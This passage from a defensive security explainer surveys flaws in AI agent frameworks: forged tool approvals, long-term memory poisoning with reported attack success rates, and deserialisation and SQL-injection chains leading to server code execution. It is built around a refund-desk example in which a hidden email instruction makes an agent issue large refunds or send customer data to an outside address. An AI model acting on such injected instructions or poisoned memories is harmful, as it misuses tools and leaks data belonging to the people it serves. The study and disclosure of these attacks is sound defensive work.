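The flaw in resumable mode was simpler to exploit because the attacker didn't need to forge an approval. ADK accepted function calls in user messages and could run them as if the model had requested them. It now rejects such calls. Ingber and Ivgi say Google assigned a CVE only to the confirmation flaw because it affects the default configuration, while resumable mode is optional. A team that checks only the CVE record could miss the resumable mode flaw, although the same upgrade fixes both.

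ADK's new checks compare an approval with the call recorded in the session. They would offer little protection if an attacker could rewrite the whole session database, because the attacker could then change the recorded call to match the approval. The application still has to control who can write to that database.

### Vercel's coding-agent packages

Vercel's two packages connect an application to the coding agents Codex and OpenCode. The agent works inside a sandbox, but the developer can give it tools that run on the host, for example to look up a password or deploy a website. A relay carries the agent's requests from the sandbox to those tools.

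The relay accepted requests from any program in the sandbox whose command line contained the path of an approved helper script, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-64650 Detail* and NVD's *CVE-2026-64651 Detail*. Whoever starts a program chooses its command line, so malicious code could include the path and then use the host's tools, which the sandbox was supposed to prevent. That code might arrive in a software package that the agent installs or in a project's build script.

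The fixed versions ignore the command line. Only after the model requests a tool, they authorize one request with that exact tool name and input, for a short time. NVD's workarounds for teams that can't upgrade are to keep untrusted projects and dependencies away from the agent or to give it only harmless host tools. The CVE description of the Codex flaw names the OpenCode package by mistake, so teams that match CVE records to software automatically should check that record by hand.

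### Signing an approval

Vercel had fixed a related flaw in the AI SDK, its general library for building AI applications, in June 2026. In the SDK's standard chat design, the server rebuilds the conversation from the messages the browser sends. A client could forge a message containing an approved tool call, and the server would run the tool with the client's arguments, according to NewReleases' *github vercel/ai ai@6.0.202*. Vercel credited Anthropic's security team and its AI model Claude with finding the flaw.

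Since that release, the server revalidates the arguments against the tool's schema and rechecks whether the tool needs approval. A competent forgery passes both checks, because a £400 refund fits the schema and the forged message already contains the required approval. The release also lets the server verify a signature, but only if the developer has supplied a secret key.

The signature is an HMAC (hash-based message authentication code), a short code that the server calculates from the pending call and the secret key. Changing even one character of the call changes the code, and nobody can calculate the right one without the key. The server sends the call and the code to the browser. When the approval comes back, the server recalculates the code from the call it has received and refuses to run the tool if the two codes differ.

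The signature protects only what the developer includes in the signed text. If the refund desk signed only the tool's name, an approval for £40 would also work for £400, so the text has to include the arguments. It should also include the session. If the refund tool takes only an amount and gets the order number from the current conversation, an approval for £40 in one conversation would look valid in another, where it would refund a different order.

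A signature alone can't prevent reuse, because an exact copy of a valid approval is also valid. The server has to give each approval a unique identifier and record its use. It should check and record the identifier in one atomic step, or two copies that arrive together could both be accepted. A server designed to run without a database therefore needs at least a small one for payments, unless the payment system itself rejects a second refund for the same order. An expiry time limits how long a stolen approval is useful.

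According to AI SDK's *Tool Approvals*, the SDK's signature covers the tool name, the call's identifier and the arguments. The guide does not guarantee that a signature is tied to a session, expires or works only once, so developers who need those protections should add them. As of autumn 2026, signing is optional and the setting still has "experimental" in its name. Changing the secret key invalidates pending approvals unless the server accepts the old key for a while.

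The first version of the signature had a flaw that could let a signature for one call pass for a different call. The SDK joined the fields with line breaks before signing them, but a tool name or identifier could also contain a line break. Two different calls could therefore produce the same text, just as joining "12" and "3" gives the same result as joining "1" and "23". Version 7.0.36 encodes the fields so that their boundaries stay clear, according to NewReleases' *github vercel/ai ai@7.0.36*.

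The SDK signs the request for approval, and the browser supplies the answer. The signature proves that the server issued the request, but not that the right person approved it. If the conversation runs in the customer's browser, the customer could receive a genuine approval request for a £400 refund and approve it. The shop has to check separately that the answer comes from a clerk's account. Signing also doesn't stop the kettle email, because a model that follows the email's hidden sentences produces a genuine tool call, which the server signs like any other.

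### Who has to check the origin

Ingber and Ivgi attribute the fault to the runtime, which ran tool calls without checking that a model had made them. They say AWS told them that the behaviour in Strands is the customer's responsibility under its shared-responsibility model, which divides security duties between AWS and its customers. trackr.live quotes AWS guidance for the harness that makes "caller authorization and input validation a customer responsibility".

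AWS's argument is reasonable for an open-source library. Strands receives messages from the application's code and has no way to distinguish those that came from a stranger. The application's developer knows where the messages come from and can control this. Resuming from the last message is safe if the framework produced every message in the history.

But the runtime receives the model's output, so it can record which calls the model made and refuse the rest. Strands already has some of the code this needs. Just above the disputed shortcut, a narrower path restores a tool call that the agent saved before an interruption. Google and Vercel put their checks in their own code, and AWS did the same for its managed service. Refusing unknown calls seems the better default for Strands too, because otherwise one missing type check in an application can open every connected tool to a caller. Applications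 that need to supply their own tool calls could turn the shortcut on.

Until then, teams that use Strands can search their logs for tools that ran without an earlier model call in the same turn, as trackr.live suggests. They should first test the search on a run that they know contains a tool call, because a search for the wrong event name will find nothing, just as it would on a clean system. A resumed approval may cause a false alarm if the log stores the original model call under an earlier run.

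## Conversation history and long-term memory

An attacker who wants to forge a tool call has to write to the framework's message store. The sender of the kettle email can't do this, but the refund agent may save the email's text there and read it again in later tasks.

Frameworks save text as conversation history or as long-term memory. Conversation history is the list of messages and tool results from one session, and frameworks usually include it in the prompt at every turn. Long-term memory holds records across sessions, and frameworks normally add only the entries that match the current task to the prompt.

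### What goes back into the prompt

LangChain keeps the history as a list of messages in the agent's state. According to LangChain's *Short-term memory*, a component called a checkpointer saves the state under a thread ID, and an agent that continues that thread gets the messages back, including the text of the kettle email.

Long histories don't fit into a prompt, so developers trim them. LangChain's sample code keeps the first message of the thread and the last three or four. If the application pastes an email into that first message, any instructions hidden in the email remain in the prompt after every trim.

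In LangGraph, the developer declares the state's fields and their types, and the step that calls the model selects what enters the prompt. LangChain's *add memory* notes that saving state doesn't automatically send all of it to the model. A false note can therefore remain in the state without effect until a developer adds its field to the prompt. LangGraph also has a store shared across threads, which LangChain recommends for data about one user or the whole application. Application-wide entries carry more risk, since one false entry can affect every customer.

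The OpenAI Agents SDK retrieves a session's full history before each run and saves all new items afterwards, according to the March 2026 version of OpenAI's *Sessions*. The application picks the session ID, which can stand for a user, a thread or a support ticket. If the whole inbox shares one ID, the kettle email goes back into the prompt for every later email, whereas a separate ID for each ticket keeps it within the kettle case. Several agents can also share a session, which exposes them all to the same text, much like a handoff that passes the conversation along.

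Google ADK stores the conversation history as a series of events in the session. Lazer and colleagues describe how AutoGen lets an application save the state of an agent or a whole team and load it later. Saved state deserves no more trust than the file or database that holds it, and in some frameworks a tampered copy can run code.

CrewAI automates more of the process by extracting and saving facts from each task's output, then adding the relevant ones to the prompt before the next task. CrewAI's *Memory* explains that a model assigns each entry a scope (a place in a tree of folders), categories and an importance score. All agents in a crew share this memory by default, according to CrewAI. If the refund desk ran as a crew of four agents, a false fact from the triage agent's task could reach the payments agent without any message between them.

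| Framework | Who can write | What separates users | What remains of the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain (autumn 2026) | The user, the model, tools and middleware | The thread ID that the application supplies | The type of each message |
| LangGraph (autumn 2026) | Steps of the graph, tools and application code | The thread ID for state, the developer's design for the store | Message types, plus any field the developer adds |
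| OpenAI Agents SDK (March 2026) | The SDK after each run, and application code | The session ID that the application supplies | The role of each message |
| Google ADK (2.5.0) | The runtime, and anyone the application lets add events | The session, if the application controls access to it | The kind of event |
| AutoGen (0.7.5) | The team's agents, and whoever can change the saved state | The saved state that the application loads | Agent IDs, which don't prove identity |
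| CrewAI (1.12.2) | A model that extracts facts, and application code | Scopes, if the developer sets them | A source field on each record |

The labels in the last column don't reliably show where content came from. OpenAI's own sample code manually adds a message with the assistant role, so that role doesn't prove that a model wrote the message. Even if a model wrote it, the content may come from a stranger's email. The source field in CrewAI appears in *CrewAI Memory*, an outside review of the code from May 2026. The field helps only if the application records the original sender there and checks it when recalling the entry.

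### Write, store, retrieve, influence

Suppose another hidden sentence in the kettle email claims that the shop's auditor gets a copy of every refund file at an outside address.

When the agent fetches the email, the framework saves the sentence in the conversation history. A day later, the customer replies with a photo of the kettle. Within one conversation, the attacker needs little luck because the framework retrieves the whole history without searching it, so the sentence can influence the model again even if the reply is harmless. Lazer and colleagues found that false claims in a conversation affected later answers in all four frameworks they tested. Once the case closes and nobody continues the thread, the sentence has no further effect unless something has copied it elsewhere.

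Long-term memory is that other place, and an attack through it has more chances to fail:

1. **Write.** The model calls a tool that saves a memory, or a separate process reads the conversation and extracts facts from it. The wording can change on the way. As *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) points out, the attack needs only the meaning to survive.
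2. **Store.** The entry "The auditor receives a copy of every refund file" goes into the database, perhaps with a category and a high importance score.
3. **Retrieve.** The next week, another customer asks for a refund on a toaster. A search for entries about refunds finds the note because it is close to the query in meaning.
4. **Influence.** The model treats the note as the shop's practice and requests an email to the outside address with the toaster customer's details.

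An attack through long-term memory has to succeed at every step, so the success rates of the steps multiply. If 90% of attempts get an entry into memory, half of those entries come up in a later search, and 60% of those change what the agent does, then 27% of attempts succeed. A test that reports only the 90% greatly overstates the danger. Measuring each step separately shows the developer where the attack fails.

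### Harm in a harmless session

The toaster customer did nothing wrong, and a filter would find nothing in the toaster email. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, express the reason in two equations. In the first session, the agent has a memory M and receives an input U, which includes any attached documents. The process W writes new entries, so the memory becomes

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M).

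In a later session with a new input U′, the search R selects entries and the model G produces the output

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′)).

The toaster email is U′, but the output also depends on M′, which still contains a sentence from the kettle email even though that email is no longer in the prompt. A guardrail that checks only new input can't catch that sentence. The guardrail would have to check the retrieved entries too, and it could still miss the sentence, because "The auditor receives a copy of every refund file" doesn't look like an attack.

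A guardrail on the conversation can also miss memory entries because of timing. Some memory managers, such as Mem0, extract entries in a separate process that may run after the agent has replied. In that case, the guardrail finishes before the manager selects what to save.

### What a summary leaves out

The model can use a tool result's message type as a hint that the text comes from outside. Code can use the message type more reliably, for example to require approval for outgoing mail while the prompt contains text from an email. Both uses work only if the framework keeps the email as a separate message.

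LangChain's summarisation middleware replaces older messages with a model-written summary. LangChain's sample does this once the history reaches 4,000 tokens and keeps the latest 20 messages unchanged. According to BestHub's *Fast Guide to LangChain DeepAgents*, a third-party tutorial, the older messages include tool results, and the summary comes back as a human-type message. Developers should check whether their version does this. If it does, a claim from the kettle email enters the history as a tool result and, once summarised, looks like something the user typed.

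Shortening a message can also remove the attribution that serves as a warning. For example, "The customer writes that the auditor gets a copy" may become "The auditor gets a copy". CrewAI's extraction of separate facts risks the same mistake.

Asking the summarising model to keep attributions may help, but no code enforces the request. It is safer for code to mark the whole summary as untrusted if any message in it came from outside. At the refund desk, this would soon apply to almost every summary, so the mark would be little help in identifying which sentence to doubt. The developer could instead leave emails out of summaries and fetch the original when the agent needs it, though this would mean longer prompts and more tool calls.

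### How much access the attacks need

An experiment that lets the attacker write directly to memory tests only the later steps of an attack. *The Containment Gap* (Hossain, Hossain et al., 2026), a study from the New Jersey Institute of Technology, describes such an experiment on a LangChain agent that decided simulated welfare claims. The agent's rule was to approve applicants with incomes below $40,000 and more than two people in the household. At the eleventh of 40 claims, the researchers inserted a fake policy note into its memory that told it to deny applicants from Region B with incomes below $30,000.

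With the small model Qwen-2.5 3B, the note turned every later decision it targeted into a denial in all three runs, and mean accuracy fell from 90.8% to 55.8%. The note worked just as reliably on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o, whose accuracy fell from 100% to 87.5%, or five wrong decisions in 40.

A more complicated rule with five conditions made the damage harder to notice. GPT-4o-mini's overall accuracy fell only from 92.5% to 90%, while wrongful denials in Region B rose from 25% to 87.5%. A team that tracked only overall accuracy would probably dismiss the change as noise.

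The 100% success rate was measured in a test where the researchers put the note into memory themselves and the agent used LangChain's `ConversationBufferMemory`, which returns the conversation without a search. The note therefore had to succeed only at the last of the four steps. LangChain's current documentation uses a checkpointer instead of that class.

Hossain and colleagues also audited LangChain, AutoGPT (an open-source autonomous agent) and the OpenAI Agents SDK against six security principles. They found that none of the three enforces any of the principles by default, and that none checks memory writes at all. However, they ran attacks only against LangChain, and they failed the OpenAI SDK on memory because, they said, it has no memory layer of its own. That reason is wrong for the March 2026 version, since OpenAI documents built-in sessions that save the conversation. The low mark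 may still be fair, because OpenAI's guide describes no check on what a session saves.

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu et al., 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that needs only an ordinary user account and a memory that all users share. The agent saves each query with its reasoning and retrieves the most similar records as worked examples for new queries. For example, the attacker asks a normal question about patient A and adds a claim that A's data is now under patient B. If the agent accepts the claim, it saves the false reasoning. The attacker then repeats the question with less and less of the claim, and the agent keeps reasoning the same way because it retrieves its own earlier records as examples. Eventually the memory holds an ordinary question with a false answer, and another user who asks about patient A gets patient B's prescription.

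Dong and colleagues tested this on a shopping agent, a medical-records agent and a question-answering agent, with GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of the attack queries produced the false reasoning, and 76.8% of the victims' later queries gave the result the attacker wanted. That success rate ranged from 57% on MIMIC-III, a hospital database, to 98.9% for shopping with GPT-4o.

The memories started empty or with four records, which favoured the attack. When the researchers increased the number of harmless queries from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate on MIMIC-III fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. On another hospital database and in the shop, it stayed above 80%. Having many harmless records in memory therefore offers some protection in some settings, but not enough to rely on.

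Pulipaka and colleagues assume, as with the kettle email, that the attacker controls a document the user gives to the assistant but has no direct access to the memory or the later conversation. They combined documents from 15 sources with false memories to make 700 test cases, and used a model to search for reusable text that makes the assistant save such memories. The attack succeeded in up to 99.8% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 95% on Kimi-K2.6. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much more resistant and saved only 15 of the 200 false memories meant to influence an agent's actions.

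The later steps reduced these rates. With an external memory manager, the whole attack changed the assistant's conversation as intended in 41.0–73.9% of tests and changed an agent's actions in up to 66% of tests on tasks close to the false memory. These combined rates are the better guide to risk, although the researchers could rewrite a memory to resemble questions they expected the user to ask, an advantage a real attacker may lack.

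An agent's vulnerability also depends on its memory system. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) tests six classes of attack on two agents and reports an average success rate of 50.46%, with more success against agents that read and write memory more aggressively. *MemoryDojo* (2026) follows poisoned text through several memory systems over many sessions and finds large differences between the systems. A team that changes its memory library should therefore repeat its tests, even if the framework and the model stay the same.

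### Remedies at the refund desk

MINJA relies on shared memory, so a separate store for each user blocks its basic form. Dong and colleagues note that an attacker could still hijack another user's account. Separating memory by user does nothing at the refund desk, because the agent has only one user, the shop. The developer has to separate the memory by customer instead.

CrewAI's scopes allow this. *Unified Memory*, a third-party guide checked against version 1.14.3a2, shows a developer saving an entry under `/users/ada`. The shop's code should take the customer from the order and set the scope itself, because a model might file the auditor sentence under general policy. The agent could then retrieve the sentence only in the kettle customer's own cases. However, the agent also couldn't learn across customers, so if thirty people reported the same faulty switch, it would treat each report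 as the first. Staff could keep a shared list of known faults that the agent can read but not change.

Source labels help most when code acts on them. If the label only appears in the prompt as "from a customer's email", the model may still follow an instruction in that email. Code can exclude entries with that label when the agent decides on amounts or recipients, but allow them when the agent writes the text of a reply. The label must carry over to every summary or fact that a model derives from the email. Labels also let the shop find and delete everything that came from the kettle email. But most of what the refund desk knows about a case comes from emails, so a strict exclusion rule would deprive the agent of much of its memory, including true statements such as a new delivery address.

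Checks on memory writes are meant to keep false entries out of the store. Hossain and colleagues built one from fixed text patterns. It cut their attack's success rate to zero in most tests and to 16.7% for GPT-4o-mini under the complicated rule, and it added less than 0.02 milliseconds per write. They acknowledge that a rephrased attack could get past the patterns. They also offer a proof that checking both writes and actions prevents lasting harm from a single false entry, but it assumes that the write check rejects every malicious write, which is hard to achieve.

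Their check would work poorly at the refund desk. It rejects any outside entry whose input isn't valid JSON, a structured data format, so it would reject ordinary customer complaints. If the agent reads the email and writes the note itself, the entry may be labeled "agent", in which case the check skips both the JSON rule and the patterns for policy changes. The remaining patterns match orders to deny people by group, and the auditor sentence contains no such order. The check also drops rejected entries silently, so staff wouldn't know what was missing from the agent's memory.

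A model could judge each entry by its meaning instead, but it would miss some malicious entries and flag some harmless ones. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag anything potentially risky. On MIMIC-III it flagged 123 of 135 malicious queries, but also 34 of 50 harmless ones. In the shopping test it flagged only 53 of 135 malicious queries and no harmless ones. *MemPoison* (2026) finds that defences at the time of writing become much weaker when an attack is spread over several entries or lies dormant until a certain context appears.

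The refund desk could do better by saving only a few fields, such as the order number, the type of fault and the preferred language, each with a fixed set of allowed values. The auditor sentence fits none of these fields, so it would not be saved. A deaf customer's request not to be phoned would also be lost, unless the developer had added a field for it.

Expiry limits how long a false entry can do harm. OpenAI's sample for encrypted sessions discards history after ten minutes, which would erase the kettle case before the customer could send a photo. A limit of 30 days suits refunds better, but at 200 emails a day the auditor sentence could affect 6,000 of them. Encryption doesn't help, because the SDK encrypts a poisoned message like any other. Expiry does little against MINJA, since the attacker can poison the memory just before the victim asks.

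If the agent repeats the auditor sentence in a new reply and the framework extracts facts from that reply, the copy gets a new date, which can keep the claim in memory after the original expires. CrewAI's recall gives weight to recent entries, so the copy may also rank higher than the original. An entry's expiry date should therefore be based on its oldest source, which again requires the framework or the application to track sources.

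The refund desk doesn't need long-term memory for much of its work, because the agent can look up prices, addresses and earlier refunds in the order database each time. This adds a query per email and makes the agent less personal, but a stranger's email can't change a price in the database.

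## Checkpoints and other framework code that attackers can reach

A false memory harms the refund desk only if a model acts on it, but saved state can also do harm before a model reads it. When a framework loads a checkpoint, it turns stored bytes back into objects, and some loaders let whoever wrote those bytes run code on the server.

### How a framework saves and reloads a run

Microsoft Agent Framework runs a workflow in rounds called supersteps. According to Microsoft, it writes a checkpoint once every step in a round has finished. The checkpoint holds the state of each step, the messages waiting for the next round, shared variables, and any pending requests and responses. The application can resume a run from the latest checkpoint or an earlier one, or load a checkpoint into a new run. *Checkpoints Are Not Durable Execution* (Schneider, 2026) lists similar features in LangGraph, CrewAI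 (which can replay tasks) and Google ADK (which resumes a run by its invocation ID).

To save the objects in its memory to a database, a program first converts them into bytes, which is called serialisation. Deserialisation rebuilds the objects from those bytes. Numbers, text and lists are easy to rebuild safely because the loader only copies values. But a refund request might be an object of a type that the shop's developer defined, with an amount, a date and its own functions. To rebuild it, the loader needs the type's name and usually calls its constructor, the function that creates objects of that type.

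The stored bytes therefore determine which function the loader calls. Python calls a constructor like any other function, so a loader that accepts any name can also call a function that runs shell commands.

Checkpoint files saved in pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, can contain malicious code. In its documentation of March 30, 2026, Microsoft warned that such a file could run arbitrary code and that the framework's own type check couldn't prevent it. The framework checked the object only after rebuilding it, when the code had already run.

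By April 15, the documentation described a safer default for checkpoints stored in files and in Microsoft's Cosmos DB database. The loader accepts a fixed set of simple Python types and the framework's own types, and raises an error for anything else. Developers can add their own types by name.

The new default restricts types but not values, so someone who can edit the file could still change a pending refund from £40 to £400. Microsoft tells developers to treat checkpoint storage as a trust boundary and never to load a checkpoint that someone may have tampered with.

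### From a search filter to code on the server

LangGraph's loader also called functions named in the stored data, and an attacker could exploit this without write access to the database. In *From SQLi to RCE*, Yarden Porat (2026), a researcher at the security company Check Point, explains how two flaws combined to make this possible.

Suppose the shop has a web page where customers can search the history of their refund cases. The page passes the customer's search filter to LangGraph's `get_state_history()` function. A filter pairs a field name with a value, such as `user_id` with `alice`.

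1. The SQLite checkpointer, which keeps checkpoints in a SQLite database, builds a query from the filter. It sends the value separately, as data, but pastes the field name into the text of the query.
2. The attacker submits a field name containing a quotation mark, which ends the name early. The database reads the rest as part of the query. This is an SQL injection, CVE-2025-67644.
3. The added text makes the database append another row to its results. The row looks like a saved checkpoint, but the attacker wrote its contents.
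4. LangGraph deserialises the row. The attacker's data names a Python module, a function in it and an argument, and the loader imports the module and calls the function. This second flaw, CVE-2026-28277, lets the attacker run commands on the server.

The fabricated row exists only in the results of that query. Restricting who can write checkpoints therefore does not stop the attack, and a later search of the stored checkpoints would not find the row.

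LangGraph's developers had already turned pickle off by default. They used MessagePack, a compact binary format for simple data, but added an extension that could rebuild Python objects, which brought back the danger that turning off pickle was supposed to remove.

According to Check Point, a compromised LangGraph server exposes the model's API keys, customer data, credentials for customer-management software, conversation history and the internal network. The refund limit in the shop's payment function would not help much, because the attacker's code could take the payment company's key from the server and use it directly. Express Computer's *Check Point finds vulnerability chain in LangGraph* contrasts this lasting access with prompt injection, which it says typically affects individual interactions. The contrast is weaker for agents with long-term memory, where one injection can affect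 many later sessions.

### Which LangGraph deployments were exposed

The full attack works only if a team hosts LangGraph itself, uses the SQLite checkpointer and lets users supply the filter. If the shop's own code set the field names and customers supplied only the values, this attack would fail even on the old version. LangChain's managed service, LangSmith Deployment, uses PostgreSQL and was not vulnerable.

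LangGraph has more than 50 million downloads a month, but that figure doesn't show how many applications met all three conditions. *The Runtime Is the Bug* (morphic, 2026) notes that GitHub's advisory on the unsafe loader reported no known attacks.

The checkpointer for Redis, another database, also pasted field names into its queries (CVE-2026-27022), and an attacker needed the same access to the filter to exploit it. The Hacker News (2026) describes the result as a bypass of access controls, which could let one customer read another's refund case. Porat demonstrates code execution only through SQLite.

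LangChain fixed the SQLite injection in `langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite` 3.0.1 on December 10, 2025, three weeks after Check Point reported it. This stopped the attack chain, but the unsafe loader remained until March 5, 2026, so an attacker who found another way to put data into a checkpoint could still have run code.

Published accounts differ on package names and versions, so teams should check both. Porat gives the loader's fix as `langgraph` 1.0.10 in one place and `langgraph-checkpoint` 4.0.1 in another, so it is safest to update both packages. Porat gives the Redis fix as 1.0.2, while The Hacker News lists only versions before 1.0.1 as affected. The Hacker News also puts `@langchain/` before the package name, which is how LangChain names its JavaScript packages.

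Porat also found smaller problems in the PostgreSQL checkpointer. It and the SQLite checkpointer both inserted values declared as integers, such as the maximum number of results, directly into queries. Python doesn't enforce declared types at runtime, so the code could have accepted text instead. LangChain changed these queries too.

### The Black Hat briefing

Porat and his colleague Shahar Tal presented their wider research at Black Hat USA on August 5, 2026, in the briefing "No Tools Required". The title means that the attacks work even if the developer hasn't connected a dangerous tool. In *Black Hat 2026*, Vaughan (2026) counts eleven vulnerabilities in LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen, Microsoft Agent Framework and Google ADK.

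Tal gives higher numbers, 21 findings and 12 CVEs, in Claroty's *Check Point's Shahar Tal on Exploiting AI Agent Frameworks*, a podcast about the research. The difference may be partly because his list of products includes Cloudflare's, which the two researchers covered in a separate talk.

Most of the flaws are types that programmers have known about for decades. Several frameworks had unsafe deserialisation. Other flaws included path traversal, where a file name leads outside the intended folder, and use-after-free, where a program uses memory it has already released. There was also server-side request forgery, where an attacker gets a server to contact an address that the attacker can't reach. On a developer's laptop, that address might belong to an agent control service that accepts any request from the same machine.

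### Data that passes for a saved object

In LangChain, the attacker's data could come through the model. LangChain's core library marks its saved objects with a reserved key, `lc`. Before versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5, the library didn't escape this key in ordinary data, so it could save data with the right structure and later load it as an object (CVE-2025-68664).

Tal describes an attack of this type, in which the attacker asks the agent to call a tool with certain parameters. The request looks fairly innocent, so a prompt injection filter may let it through. When LangChain reloads the saved data, it creates an object of a class the attacker chose.

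Tal calls the result remote code execution, but Porat writes that LangGraph's JSON loader, which Check Point examined in earlier research called LangGrinch, does not lead to code execution. They may be describing different loading paths. Creating the wrong object can also do harm even if no shell command runs, for example if the object reads a password from the server's environment.

Microsoft Agent Framework had a related flaw before its 1.0 release. According to morphic's summary of The Register's report on the briefing, one user's injected content could place a payload in checkpoint data, and the payload ran on the server when another user rewound the session. The kettle email could place a payload on Monday that ran on Thursday, when a clerk rewound the case to correct a mistake.

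Microsoft told The Register that it had hardened the framework against this attack, and it paid the researchers $10,000. Tal recalls that Microsoft reworked the whole way the framework saves state. The April documentation still describes pickle, but with the restricted loader.

Agent Framework's saved data uses markers to identify pickled objects, much as LangChain uses its reserved key. Both formats mix instructions to the loader with untrusted text, and prompt injection exploits the same kind of mixing in a model's input. Because a loader follows fixed rules, a programmer can remove or escape every marker in outside data so that a correct loader treats it as plain text, but there is no equivalent safeguard for a model.

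### Opening and writing files

Some attacks start as soon as an agent opens a file. If a customer attaches a receipt as a PDF, the framework has to extract its text before the model can read it. Tal says CrewAI used a vulnerable PDF parser that dated from 2005. CrewAI's developers only wanted the text, but the function they called also processed images, fonts, compressed data and embedded actions. A malicious PDF could exploit the parser without containing any text aimed at the model.

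Semantic Kernel, one of Agent Framework's two predecessors, had two flaws that a model could trigger. In the Python version, an attacker could run code through the search filter of the in-memory vector store, which finds stored text by meaning (CVE-2026-26030). Microsoft fixed this in version 1.39.4. Cantina's *When prompt injection turns an AI agent framework into host-level code execution* dates Microsoft's research on both flaws to May 7, 2026.

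A model that copies a customer's words into a search filter is working as intended. If the framework then evaluates the filter as code, a better model could help only by recognising those words as an attack. Validation in the framework can reject them even if the model misses the attack.

The other flaw was in the .NET version, where the model could call a file-transfer function and set the host path it wrote to (CVE-2026-25592). This also fits OWASP's definition of excessive agency, since few tasks require an agent to have write access to every folder on the machine. Another program would still have to run the file, which may happen if it is written to the right place. Microsoft fixed the function in version 1.71.0 and suggested a list of permitted paths as a workaround.

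Google ADK had a developer component that could write files. Check Point reported that generated Python could run when the program imported it, exposing the credentials available to that process. According to morphic's summary of The Register's reporting, Google first disputed the finding, then made changes and paid $3,133.70. Callahan, in *Check Point Finds 11 Flaws Across Every Major Agent Framework*, also reports that Google initially refused to call it a bug. morphic found no Google advisory confirming the whole account.

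A sandbox for model-written code can also have flaws. Tal says he and Porat broke the isolation between customers in Cloudflare Workers, the runtime beneath Cloudflare's Code Mode. They could read other customers' secrets by sending JavaScript to a worker, which is a normal use of the service.

### Fixes without a public number

Tal says Cloudflare rated two of the flaws in its code critical and paid for the findings but published no CVE or advisory, citing its policy for the project. Developers can run the Workers runtime on their own servers, and without an advisory, a team still using a version from January 2026 may never learn that it needs the June fixes.

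The Microsoft and Google cases had no CVE numbers either as of August 6, according to morphic. Microsoft's reason was that Agent Framework was still a preview when Check Point reported the problem. That makes it less likely that many companies were running the flawed code in production. But a scanner that relies on CVE numbers would not warn a team that built on the preview and never upgraded, so teams should also compare their installed versions with the current releases.

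### What the model has to do

The table sorts the better-documented cases by how much the attack depends on the model. In the first three, training the model to resist injected instructions would make no difference once the vulnerable code received the attacker's input.

| Case | What the attacker supplies | What the model has to do | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph with SQLite | A search filter | Nothing | Code runs on the server |
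| LangGraph with Redis | A search filter | Nothing | The attacker bypasses access controls |
| CrewAI's PDF parser | A malicious document | At most, choose to open it | The file attacks the parser |
| LangChain's core library | A request that leads to specially structured data | Produce that data | LangChain creates an object the attacker chose |
| Microsoft Agent Framework preview | Injected content with a payload | Let the content into the saved state | Code runs when someone rewinds the session |
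| Semantic Kernel for Python | Text for a search filter | Pass the text to the search | Code runs on the host |
| Semantic Kernel for .NET | Instructions to transfer a file | Call the function with the attacker's path | The attacker writes a file on the host |

The attacks in the lower rows depend on what the model does, but they don't always require it to break its instructions. Passing a search term to a search tool breaks no rule in the system prompt, so a test that counts only the forbidden instructions the model follows could miss the attack.

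### Whether the framework is the real bug

Vaughan sums up the Check Point research as showing that the bug is the agent framework itself, not prompt injection. Thacker (2025) had already argued in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* that injection is usually a way to deliver an attack and "almost never the root cause". Thacker concedes there are exceptions. He also has a stake in the question, since he says the confusion costs him and other bug hunters money.

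The claim fits the LangGraph chain well, because the chain involves no model and a database fix stops the attack. It also fits Semantic Kernel, where injected text may start the attack but the framework can block the dangerous operation.

Even if the shop installed every patch in this section, the model could still read the hidden sentences in the kettle email and request a large refund through a tool that works as its developer intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security calls prompt injection an unsolved architectural problem. O'Reilly similarly describes it as a structural property of language models, not a bug that a future model will lack.

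Check Point's findings also can't show which of the two problems causes more harm, because Porat and Tal set out to find flaws in frameworks and so found only software flaws. Comparing the two would require examining a broad set of real incidents and determining how each began. Tal expects very few agent failures this year to be the model's fault, because models' internal defences are improving. But Pulipaka and colleagues found that attacks on long-term memory got false entries past GPT-5.5, a recent model, in nearly every test.

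Patching is also harder when a flaw comes from a combination of decisions. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) reports that Elad Meged of Novee Security repeatedly extracted secrets from Anthropic's Claude Code Action, which runs a coding agent on software projects. The system approved a command because it looked safe, then published the output by default. Anthropic fixed each flaw, but Meged kept finding others. By the last round, he could recover secrets without contacting an outside server or leaving a log entry.

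Meged also says that injection was only the delivery mechanism, but his experience suggests that some flaws in the software around a model are almost as hard to remove as injection. A loader can follow a simple rule, such as never calling a function named in untrusted data. It is much harder to write a rule for whether a harmless command's output will reveal a secret three steps later.

Tal advises continuing to try to prevent injections but assuming that some will succeed. The shop needs both patches and limits on its tools, because a patched loader won't stop a prompt injection from making the model request a £400 refund, and an attacker who can run code in the same process can bypass a £40 limit in the refund function.

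## Handoffs and delegation between agents

Splitting the refund desk into four agents looks like a good way to limit the harm from the kettle email, because the triage agent that reads strangers' emails has no refund tool, and the payments agent that has one never opens an email.

The triage agent still has to give the payments agent information about the case, which may include text from the email. Frameworks differ in how much of that text they pass on and in whether a model or the developer chooses the receiving agent.

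### Five ways of passing work

In a handoff, one agent gives control to another. *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI* (Nguyen and Husain, 2025) describes how agents pass work in a seven-agent university information system built in both AutoGen and CrewAI. In AutoGen's Swarm design, the model hands over a case by calling a transfer tool, much as in the OpenAI Agents SDK. The receiving agent gets the complete conversation and keeps control until it finishes or transfers the case again, possibly straight to another specialist. In this kind of handoff, the payments agent would read the kettle email after all, because it inherits the conversation containing it.

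In delegation, a supervisor keeps control, gives a specialist a subtask and reads the result. CrewAI's hierarchical process works this way, and its specialists never contact each other directly. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) includes a CrewAI log in which the supervisor delegates through a tool call with three fields: the task, some context and the name of the coworker. Developers can get a similar arrangement by registering one agent as a tool of another. Delegation passes less text between agents than a full handoff does, but a model writes the task and the context, so a sentence from the email can end up in either field.

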